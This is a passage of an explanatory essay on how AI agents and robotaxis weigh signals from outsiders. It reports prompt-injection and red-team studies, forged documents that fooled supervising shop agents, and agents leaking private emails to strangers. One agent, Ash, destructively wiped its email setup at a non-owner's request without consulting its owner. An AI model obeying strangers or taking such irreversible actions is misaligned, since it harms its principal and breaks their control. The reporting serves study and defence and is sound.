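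| DeepSeek V3.1 | 34% | 29% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5% | 5% | 6% |

A paragraph of instructions from a business can therefore make some models much safer, but barely affects others. Judging a model by how well it obeys its developer can be misleading. Grok 4.20, for example, kept to the system's rules 93% of the time when users challenged them.

Models were better at refusing harmful actions than at reporting honestly. On average, they resisted 94% of instructions to close other customers' support tickets, but only 45% of instructions to misrepresent what a source contained. An assistant that would never send a stranger money might still give its user a false summary if an email contains instructions to do so. The user may then make the harmful decision themselves, based on that summary.

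McCauley and colleagues generated their scenarios in advance from templates, so Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 100%, may still be vulnerable to an attacker who studies what failed and tries again. Their results date from July 2026 and don't cover models released since.

### Customers who asked for a discount

If an agent does what it is asked, bystanders can instruct it openly, without hiding instructions in a document. In Project Vend, an experiment in spring 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and was supposed to make a profit. Its customers were mostly Anthropic staff, who messaged it over the office chat system. They were bystanders to the shop even though they worked for the company that made the model.

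According to Anthropic's account, customers persuaded the agent to issue many discount codes and lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When someone questioned the point of an employee discount in a shop where nearly every customer was an employee, the agent announced that it would end discounts, but resumed them within days.

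In a second phase, Anthropic added another AI agent as the shopkeeper's boss. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the boss still approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. The boss was apparently swayed by the same appeals as the agent it supervised.

The Wall Street Journal tried a version in its newsroom in late 2025. Reporters persuaded the agent to cut its prices to zero, and it gave away a PlayStation 5 and lost more than $1,000. This agent was also given a second agent as its boss, but a reporter then produced forged board documents suspending the boss's powers. Both agents accepted the documents, and the shop went back to giving everything away.

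The customers in both trials enjoyed testing the agent, so ordinary shoppers would probably have cost it less. Anthropic has also since released much stronger models. The newsroom trial still clearly illustrates why an agent that obeys the right person has little protection if anyone can pose as that person.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents, each with an owner, a mailbox and its own computer to control. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents by chat and email and tried to make them misbehave.

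The agents carried out most requests from people who did not own them, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. They listed and transferred files, ran commands and created documents, even when the task had no obvious purpose and did nothing for the owner. They refused openly suspicious requests, such as requests for their own configuration files, and one agent refused to help forge an email.

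A researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned the senders and subject lines of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and then the full text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a stranger the social security number in an email, but sent the whole email when the stranger asked for that instead, including the number, bank account and medical details. Jarvis had reacted to how sensitive the request sounded and overlooked what the reply would reveal.

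The two agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 also obeyed strangers, although that model had a perfect score in the test by McCauley and colleagues. A model can be very good at ignoring instructions planted in documents and still fail to check who is talking to it. In the test, the stranger's instruction was inside a document while the user asked for something else. In the laboratory, strangers spoke to the agents directly, much as the owners did, and often asked for things no owner had forbidden.

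These cases don't give a failure rate. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, and they point out that one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. The agents' software was also in early development and often broke down for unrelated reasons.

### Giving away a principal's position

An outsider can also get what they want without giving any instruction. If a landlord asks how flexible a tenant is on rent, the tenant's agent weakens the tenant's negotiating position by answering frankly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Loyal Agents* that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints in a rental negotiation. In financial-advice scenarios, it changed its recommendations because of invented endorsements and false urgency.

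They measure leakage by asking another model to reconstruct the principal's secrets from the agent's reply. Each secret has a weight *w* of 1 to 3 for how damaging it is, and a score *s* from 0 to 1 for how much the other side could recover:

*L* = Σ*wᵢsᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*

Suppose a tenant has three secrets: a maximum rent (weight 3), a moving deadline (weight 2) and a dislike of the present flat (weight 1). If the agent reveals the maximum rent completely, a third of the dislike and nothing about the deadline, the leakage is 3.33/6, or about 0.56.

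In training, the agent's reward is *U* − 0.5*L*, where *U* measures progress on the task and *L* measures how much the agent leaks. Complete success with that leak would earn about 0.72. An agent that said nothing useful would leak nothing but make no progress, so it would earn 0.

Training small models this way cut leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges and improved their performance on the task itself by up to 11 points. At least in these negotiations, models could protect the principal without being less useful. An agent can also withhold a budget and still be honest with the landlord, who has no right to know it.

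### Outsiders who are right

Agents can be too dismissive as well as too obliging. Someone may write to an email assistant to say that it has the wrong address, that its invoice contains an error or that they want no more messages. These people can't give the assistant orders, but it should usually act on what they tell it. Other messages are harder to judge, such as one correcting a supplier's bank details, which may be honest but looks much like what fraudsters send.

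The Project Vend shopkeeper had given in to customers who wanted discounts, but it also failed by ignoring one who was trying to help. That customer pointed out that the agent was trying to sell Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and the agent carried on.

One of the laboratory agents, Doug, made both mistakes in a single conversation. When a researcher asked it to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug became suspicious and refused, but revealed the owner's private email address while doing so. Doug could have passed on the meeting request without harm, but should have protected the address. Making Doug more suspicious in general would not have fixed this.

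Companies check for excessive caution. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) warns that models can learn to score well on safety by refusing even harmless requests. The hierarchy training seems to have mostly avoided this.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests handled correctly, own test | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests handled correctly, outside test | 0.91 | 0.90 |
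| Win rate in chat against an older model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The trained model didn't refuse noticeably more often, but its ordinary answers became a little worse. That matters in a product people use all day, though the training is probably still worthwhile for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

These figures don't measure how often an agent ignores a legitimate notice. The refusal tests use harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a request for a password that isn't confidential. McCauley and colleagues report that models succeeded on 98.3% of ordinary tool-based tasks, but those tasks included no conflicting instructions from outside. Huang and colleagues judge a decision by whether it rests on evidence the principal authorised, not by whether an outsider's claim was true. An agent that ignored everything outsiders said could do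 well on all of these measures.

### When "be my guest" means "please pay"

Deciding who has authority doesn't help an agent understand what people mean. In Iran, a taxi driver may refuse the fare and tell the passenger to be his guest. Under taarof, the Persian custom of polite refusal and insistence, the passenger is expected to insist on paying, and the driver then accepts. A passenger who took the offer literally would leave without paying, even though the driver didn't mean to give up the fare.

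Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested language models on the custom of taarof in *We Politely Insist* (2025). They wrote 450 role-play scenarios covering 12 kinds of social situation and had native speakers check them. Where taarof was appropriate, the five models scored 40 to 48 percentage points below native speakers. Many of the wrong answers still counted as polite by standard measures.

The models did better when the researchers wrote to them in Persian, and extra training improved their answers considerably. They may therefore have known more about the custom than their English answers showed. All five models are now old, and the gap may be much smaller in current ones. The same kind of mistake could still be expensive for an agent that shops or negotiates abroad, because a shopkeeper who says "it's nothing" may be inviting the customer to insist on paying.

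### Easier to forge, easier to check

Text is easier to fake than a signal on the road. Someone impersonating an officer needs a convincing uniform and has to stand in traffic, while the Journal's reporter only needed a document. Text also reaches many agents at once. A "flash for cash" driver can trap one victim at a time, but a planted instruction that worked on only one assistant in 1,000 would still succeed 1,000 times if it were sent to a million of them. Assistants built on the same model are also likely to share weaknesses, much as robotaxis running the same software repeat each other's mistakes.

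Software agents do have an important advantage, because most of their work can wait. An email assistant can usually leave a message until its user has looked at it, while the taxi has only a few seconds before the van arrives. But an agent can also ask its user too often. The Model Spec warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to approving everything, and they would then approve the harmful request too.

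The agent also has to ask the right person. In the laboratory, a researcher called Natalie, who didn't own the agent Ash, told it a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and eventually suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked Natalie twice to confirm, and she did both times. Ash then wiped its own email setup without consulting its owner. The message was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall everything by hand.

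## How should an agent act when it cannot tell what a signal means?

An agent can often act sensibly without being certain what a signal means. It has to compare the harm a wrong guess could do with the harm of waiting, and see whether it can easily find out more. The taxi facing the flashing van should watch whether the van stops, require far more evidence to go than to stay put, and move forward in small steps that it can reverse. Each of these habits fails in some situations, and people who know that a car has them can exploit them.

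### Putting numbers on the flash

All the numbers here are made up. Suppose that one van in five yields at this junction, so the chance that the van will yield is 0.2 before the taxi sees any signal. In town A, drivers flash 30% of the time when they are yielding and 5% of the time when they are not. In town B, the percentages are reversed.

Bayes' rule gives the new probability after each piece of evidence, and is simplest to apply using odds. A probability of 0.2 is the same as odds of 0.25 to 1. The taxi multiplies these odds by how many times more likely the evidence is from a yielding van than from one that isn't yielding. In town A, a yielding van is six times as likely to flash, so the odds rise to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.60. In town B, a yielding van is only one-sixth as likely to flash, so the probability falls to 0.04.

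Now suppose the van stops short of the junction. If 90% of yielding drivers stop there, and 1% of other drivers stop there for another reason, a yielding van is 90 times as likely to stop there as one that isn't yielding. The evidence from the taxi multiplies the odds again.

| What the taxi has seen | Chance the van is yielding, town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A flash | 0.60 | 0.04 |
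| A flash and a stop | 0.993 | 0.79 |
| A stop without a flash | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Say that waiting costs 1 and that turning in front of a van that isn't yielding costs 100. If *p* is the chance that the van is yielding, turning costs 100(1 − *p*) on average. This is less than 1 only when *p* is above 0.99. More generally, if waiting costs *W* and a wrong "go" costs *C*, the taxi should go only when

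*p* > 1 − *W*/*C*

Only the combination of a flash and a stop in town A passes this test. In town B, turning after the same combination would have an average loss of 21.

The stop changes the odds 15 times as much as the flash does in town A, which is a reason to give movement more weight than gestures. This rule fails when the signaller isn't travelling, like an officer on foot, or when the movement has another cause, as with the lorry on the road to Nara.

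### How fragile is the answer?

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the flash and the stop are independent once we know whether the driver is yielding, which may be false. Drivers who stop for a pedestrian might also flash to invite that pedestrian across. If they do so 30% of the time, they flash as often as the yielding drivers who stop, and the flash no longer distinguishes the two groups. The probability in town A then drops from 0.993 to 0.957 and the expected loss from turning rises from 0.7 to about 4.3, so a taxi that assumed independence would go when it should wait.

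The taxi also has to know which town it is in. If it thinks A and B are equally likely, a flash is as likely from a van that yields as from one that doesn't, so the taxi should ignore the flash. To go when a van flashes and stops, it would need to be about 94% sure that it was in town A. It could hardly be that sure near a border between two conventions, like the ones in Fukuyama and Kita's simulation.

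A collision may also be much more than 100 times as bad as a short wait. If it were 1,000 times as bad, the taxi would need a probability of 0.999, and even a flash and a stop in town A would not be enough. The taxi could then look for more evidence, such as the van standing still for several seconds with an empty road ahead of it.

The loss from waiting can also be greater than 1. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) reports that one rider complained that a robotaxi "keeps letting others go" and remembered seeing it stand still for more than 30 minutes. Even if the rider overestimated the delay, a car that waits at every junction until it is certain may be held up for a long time.

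### Looking before turning

The van's driver can yield only for the van, so the taxi has to consider everyone else separately. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a cyclist the taxi can't see is coming up beside the van, and that hitting the cyclist would also count as a harm of 100. This adds 2 to the expected harm of turning. Even in town A, after a flash and a stop, the expected harm of going now would be about 2.7, so waiting is better.

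The taxi can also edge forward until its sensors can see past the van. Suppose that if it sees nobody, the chance that it has missed a cyclist is 0.1%. The expected loss from turning is then 0.74 from the van plus 0.1 from the cyclist, or about 0.84 in total. The taxi can go, though the remaining 0.16 has to cover the time and risk of edging out. In town B, edging forward wouldn't help, because nearly all the expected loss comes from the van.

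Edging forward is attractive because the taxi can stop again. An email assistant can similarly draft a reply without sending it, or archive a message instead of deleting it. But whether a step can be undone depends on who else is nearby. Once the front of the taxi is in the cyclist's path, stopping doesn't undo the step. The driver in *Clarke v Winchurch* crept out carefully, and the moped still hit the car. The van's driver may also think the creeping taxi is taking its turn. At a railway crossing, edging forward could leave the front of the taxi on the track, which would be worse than staying back or driving straight across.

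The taxi should keep checking while it turns, because a driver who has offered to wait may lose patience. If the van starts to roll before the taxi has entered the van's lane, the taxi can stop. Past a certain point, stopping would leave the taxi broadside in front of the van, so it should finish the turn. The software's designers need to decide in advance where that point is, because software that kept reconsidering could hesitate in the van's path.

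When there is time, the taxi can ask its operator. Suppose a remote assistant judges correctly 95% of the time whether a van is yielding. If the probability that the van is yielding was 0.2 beforehand, a "yes" would raise it to only 0.83. The answer is more useful when combined with other evidence. If the van has stopped without flashing in town A, a "yes" would raise the probability from 0.94 to about 0.997, provided the assistant's mistakes are independent of the car's. They may not be, since both rely on the same cameras. Asking also didn't work for Waymo's cars when an assistant misjudged the school bus in Austin, and when staff couldn't keep up with requests during the San Francisco power cut.

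An email assistant usually has more time to ask, and it can use the same formula to decide when to do so. Suppose its user has told it to handle routine notices from suppliers, and that interrupting the user counts as a loss of 1. If acting on a false delivery date would be a loss of 20, the assistant can go ahead once it is 95% sure the notice is genuine. If changing a supplier's payment details on a false notice would send money to a fraudster, a loss of 5,000, it would have to be 99.98% sure. An email alone will rarely justify that much confidence, so the assistant should ask the user before changing the details.

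### Why "stop" needs less evidence than "go"

Suppose the taxi is moving and a stranger on the pavement raises a palm. Stopping does 1 unit of harm, while driving on does 100 if the stranger is warning of a real danger. If the chance of a real danger is *q*, the expected harm of driving on is 100*q*, so the taxi should stop whenever *q* is above 0.01, or 1%. With the same harms, it should act on a "go" signal only if it is 99% sure that driving on is safe.

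Crash research gives some support for this asymmetry. Markkula and colleagues cite a study in which a key contributor to fatal crashes at junctions was one driver's assumption that another would yield. A taxi that accepted "go" too readily would make the same mistake. The study concerned fatal crashes, however, so it doesn't show how much harm drivers cause by hesitating.

A threshold of 1% also makes the taxi very easy to stop. Software that detects gestures where there are none, as GPT-4o often did in the street clips, might stop the taxi when somebody adjusts a hat. Anyone who wanted to annoy the passenger could also stop it with a hand gesture. The taxi can limit these problems by slowing down first, which gives it longer to look and usually disrupts traffic less than a full stop.

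The asymmetry disappears if stopping is dangerous. Suppose the taxi is on a railway crossing when someone on the far side raises a palm. Stopping on the rails would cause an average harm of 60 because a train might come, so the taxi should stop there only if the chance of a danger ahead is above 60%. If there is room, it should clear the rails and stop on the far side.

A company could therefore give its cars a better rule than "when in doubt, stop": when in doubt, a car should go to the nearest place where it can safely wait. At most junctions, the car is already in such a place. On a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway, it has to keep moving to reach one.

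### Using people as sensors

The taxi can learn about parts of the road it can't see by watching people who can see them. If a car in the next lane brakes before a crosswalk, there may be a pedestrian in front of it. *People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) turned this everyday inference into a method for driverless cars.

Five people each spent about an hour in a driving simulator, approaching a crosswalk where a pedestrian sometimes appeared from behind a bus stop. This produced 1,440 encounters. The researchers sorted the drivers' behaviour into ten typical patterns, based on their distance from the crosswalk and their speed and acceleration over the previous half-second. They then divided the road ahead into squares and measured how often each pattern occurred when a given square was occupied and when it was empty. When a new driver shows one of these patterns,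 Bayes' rule gives the chance that each hidden square is occupied, just as it gives the chance that a flashing van will yield.

The maps this produced were much closer to the truth than maps that ignored the driver. Their average error was 0.17, compared with 1.09, where 0 is a perfect match.

The researchers also tested a version of the method on videos of real streets. It first gave every hidden position an equal probability of containing the pedestrian, then updated these probabilities using the driver's behaviour. The table shows the probability it gave to the pedestrian's true position.

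| What the visible driver was doing | Probability given to the true position |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the driver | 0.064 |
| Stopped | 0.257 |
| Slowing down | 0.080 |
| Speeding up | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly | 0.027 |
| Moving fast | 0.002 |

A stopped car made the method four times as likely to look in the right place for the pedestrian, but a fast-moving one made it about 30 times less likely. Afolabi and colleagues had few examples of cars moving at a steady speed and think such cars reveal little without more context. The result still suggests that an agent should not treat a confident driver as proof that the road is clear, because the driver may not have seen the pedestrian either.

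The van's stop is strong evidence that the driver is yielding, but the driver may be yielding to somebody on foot. If the stop made a hidden person four times as likely, the 2% chance in the earlier example would become 8%, and the expected loss from turning without looking would be about 8.7. The taxi would then have more reason to look past the van before turning, even though the van would also be more likely to wait.

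A later paper, *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021), combined evidence from several drivers, using recordings from a busy junction without traffic lights. Its system predicts several possible scenes ahead of each visible driver, since someone driving at a steady speed may be in traffic or on an empty road. It then combines the drivers' evidence while distinguishing missing information from conflicting information. In one example, four drivers had stopped because of a car the system couldn't see, and the system correctly inferred that something was there.

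The system classified 72% of hidden squares correctly, compared with 68% for the original method. But on occupied squares, its accuracy was only 66%, compared with 83%. The overall figure improved because most hidden squares were empty. For a taxi about to turn, failing to predict a hidden car is much worse than predicting one that isn't there, so the original method might be the safer choice despite its lower overall score. Itkina and colleagues point out that the original method tended to classify hidden areas as occupied, and that theirs better captured the overall layout of the hidden traffic.

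*Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors* (Mun, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of inference to choose a robot's path. In simulation, a robot that could see only three metres had to cross a space where six people were walking. It collided with someone in 9% of runs, compared with 18% to 21% for similar robots that didn't infer who was hidden, and it arrived sooner. The simulated people never moved out of the robot's way, which real people usually would, but a taxi would still need to be far safer than this.

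Hidden road users are still hard to predict. Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026), in *Don't double it*, trained a model to predict them from Waymo's driving data. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.18 and 0.48, depending partly on how much of the scene was hidden. It did better than its predecessor, but in one example both models missed a car that had been out of sight from the start. At settings meant to catch most hidden road users, fewer than 2% of the places the earlier model marked as occupied really were, so a car that braked for all of them would hardly move.

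Inferences this weak can still justify slowing down or edging forward for a better view, because those actions need little evidence. They can't justify a turn that the taxi would otherwise classify as unsafe.

### When the sender has something to gain

The calculation so far treats a flash as a fact about local drivers, but a driver can also flash to get a particular response from the taxi. A headlight flash is close to what game theorists call "cheap talk", a message that costs nothing to send, doesn't commit the sender and can't be verified. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that such messages generally lead to good outcomes and the view that nobody should ever believe them.

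A van driver who means to keep going usually has no reason to flash "go ahead", because neither driver wants a crash. Their interests still differ over who goes first. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) showed that cheap talk can help people coordinate in situations like this, but not completely if their interests conflict even slightly.

Another made-up example shows the size of the effect. The taxi and the van meet at a gap wide enough for one. Going first is worth 2 and going second is worth 1, but both get 0 if they both go or both wait. Suppose they use the same strategy and neither can do better by changing it alone. Without signals, each goes with a probability of two-thirds, and one goes while the other waits 44% of the time at the first attempt. If each first signals "I'll go" or "I'll wait", and they act on the signals when these differ, the success rate rises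 to 62%. It doesn't reach 100% because each prefers to go first and signals "I'll go" 80% of the time, so the signals often clash. A road sign giving one direction priority would raise the rate to 100%, as long as both drivers obeyed it.

In *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users*, Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling simulated a driver trying to join another lane. The driver already in that lane might be attentive or distracted, and willing or unwilling to let the other in. The researchers ran 30,000 encounters for each kind of communication. The table gives the results when the drivers didn't know each other's preferences and capabilities.

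| What the joining driver could use | Crashes | Near misses | Average payoff, driver in the lane | Average payoff, joining driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither movement cues nor signals | 14 | 63 | −1.154 | −0.967 |
| Movement cues | 12 | 74 | −1.085 | −0.909 |
| Movement cues and signals | 9 | 74 | −1.017 | −0.827 |

Both drivers did better with signals, even though each cared only about their own payoff. Crashes became rarer but near misses became more common, and Bitar and colleagues suggest that communication encouraged the joining driver to take more calculated risks. The crash counts are too small to support firm conclusions. When the drivers knew more about each other, movement cues brought most of the benefit and signals added little. A taxi may therefore gain most from reading signals when it knows least about the other driver.

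The simulation doesn't explain why drivers would signal honestly, because the researchers fixed how often they did. Willing drivers sent a friendly signal 80% of the time and unwilling drivers 20% of the time. Unwilling drivers couldn't learn to send friendly signals more often, even if those signals worked. The results therefore show that mostly honest signals can benefit both sides, but not that selfish drivers would keep signaling honestly.

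A "flash for cash" driver has a reason to lie. Flashing and driving on wouldn't fool a taxi that waited for the van to stop, but a determined fraudster could stop too, then accelerate once the taxi began to turn. In town A, if one van in 1,000 did this, the chance that a van that had flashed and stopped was really yielding would fall from 0.993 to about 0.97, and the taxi should wait. Even one such van in about 7,000 would bring the probability down to the threshold. The real rate is probably much lower at most junctions, but a taxi that trusts one combination of signals gives fraudsters a reason to copy that combination.

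Pedestrians can exploit a careful car without sending a false signal. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Even when they have priority, pedestrians usually give way to human drivers, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. If a driverless car is certain to stop, a pedestrian can step out whenever the car has room to brake. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as writing that, for the passenger, it would be like driving among "unaccompanied five-year-old children". Millard-Ball expects such crossings to slow driverless cars so much in dense city centres that people may switch to walking and cycling.

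On this argument, a car's good behaviour can change how pedestrians behave only if they know which cars will stop. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that people may be unable to tell driverless cars from others while both share the road. A robotaxi covered in sensors is easy to recognise, so this confusion protects it less than it would an ordinary-looking driverless car. Most pedestrians may also not want to hold up strangers, which a model of self-interested players leaves out.

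One proposed answer is to make yielding less certain. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a model in which a car and a pedestrian repeatedly choose to go slowly or fast as their paths converge. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to, so the pedestrian always faces a small chance that the car will keep going.

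Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a real driverless vehicle that followed this model. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians had to take tiny steps to walk slowly too. They behaved much as the model predicted until the last metre. But the best fit implied that they would accept a collision to avoid three seconds of delay, which people would obviously not do with a normal car. Soni and Fox suggest that people may partly have been avoiding the discomfort of having the vehicle so close.

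A person sitting in the vehicle could cut its power, and did so three times. Each time, the pedestrian later said they had deliberately tested that person and would have been less aggressive without the safeguard. This fits Millard-Ball's argument, though three incidents are only anecdotes. The experiment also didn't include a vehicle that always yielded for comparison, so it can't show whether the threat of not yielding restrained pedestrians.

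A company could hardly defend a car that sometimes chose not to stop for a person in its path. Soni and Fox suggest a milder approach, in which the car could come uncomfortably close to pedestrians instead of threatening to hit them. That would deter people who were testing the car, but it would also frighten someone who had stepped out by mistake. Losing some time to people who take advantage of the car seems better, at least while they remain few.

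### Fixed rules or judgement?

A company could program its taxis to follow a fixed rule, such as "never turn because of a flash", or to weigh the evidence each time. In town A, leaving the hidden cyclist aside, the difference is small. A taxi that waits for all of the next 1,000 vans has a total loss of 1,000. About 54 of those vans will flash and stop. If the taxi turns in front of those 54 and waits for the rest, its expected loss is about 986, only 14 less.

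If stopping and flashing are dependent in the way described earlier, the same policy costs about 1,184. The company would be risking a loss of 184 to gain 14, so it should prefer the fixed rule unless it is at least 93% sure that the two are independent. A fixed rule is most valuable where using judgement would gain little if its assumptions are right and lose a lot if they are wrong. A rule is also easier to test, and other drivers can learn what to expect from it.

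Suppose instead that waiting in front of a stopped van counts as a loss of 5, because traffic builds up behind both vehicles. Turning after a flash and a stop then reduces the total loss by about 232 per 1,000 vans if the evidence is independent and by 42 if it isn't, so the rule is worse under either assumption.

Judgement has advantages over fixed rules besides saving time. Whoever writes a rule can't foresee every situation. Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that a car that always assumes the worst about what it can't see can cause deadlocks in dense traffic, or become dangerous itself because others can't predict what it will do. They give this as background to their own method and didn't test it, but a driver behind the taxi would plausibly be surprised if it braked for a car it had only assumed was there.

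A predictable rule helps both honest people and cheats. A pedestrian with poor eyesight needs to know that the taxi will stop, but that knowledge also helps someone who wants to trap its passenger. A car that uses judgement can be harder to exploit, but only because its behaviour is less predictable for everyone.

Rules work better than judgement for formal signals, as Waymo's first school-bus recall illustrates. A driverless taxi also needs a few absolute limits, such as not entering a railway crossing unless there is room to leave it. Within those limits, it should use judgement to interpret informal signals, because their meaning depends on the place and the people.

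The company can make much of that judgement before the taxi reaches the junction. It can do the calculation with local data and give its cars a simple policy. In town A, for example, a taxi might edge forward, look and then turn after a driver flashes and stops, while in town B it would ignore the flash. Engineers can test such a policy, and the company can revise it when drivers' habits change. The software then only has to detect when a situation doesn't fit, such as when the van has stopped beside a crowd of schoolchildren. The taxi should wait then, because the flash may be for them.
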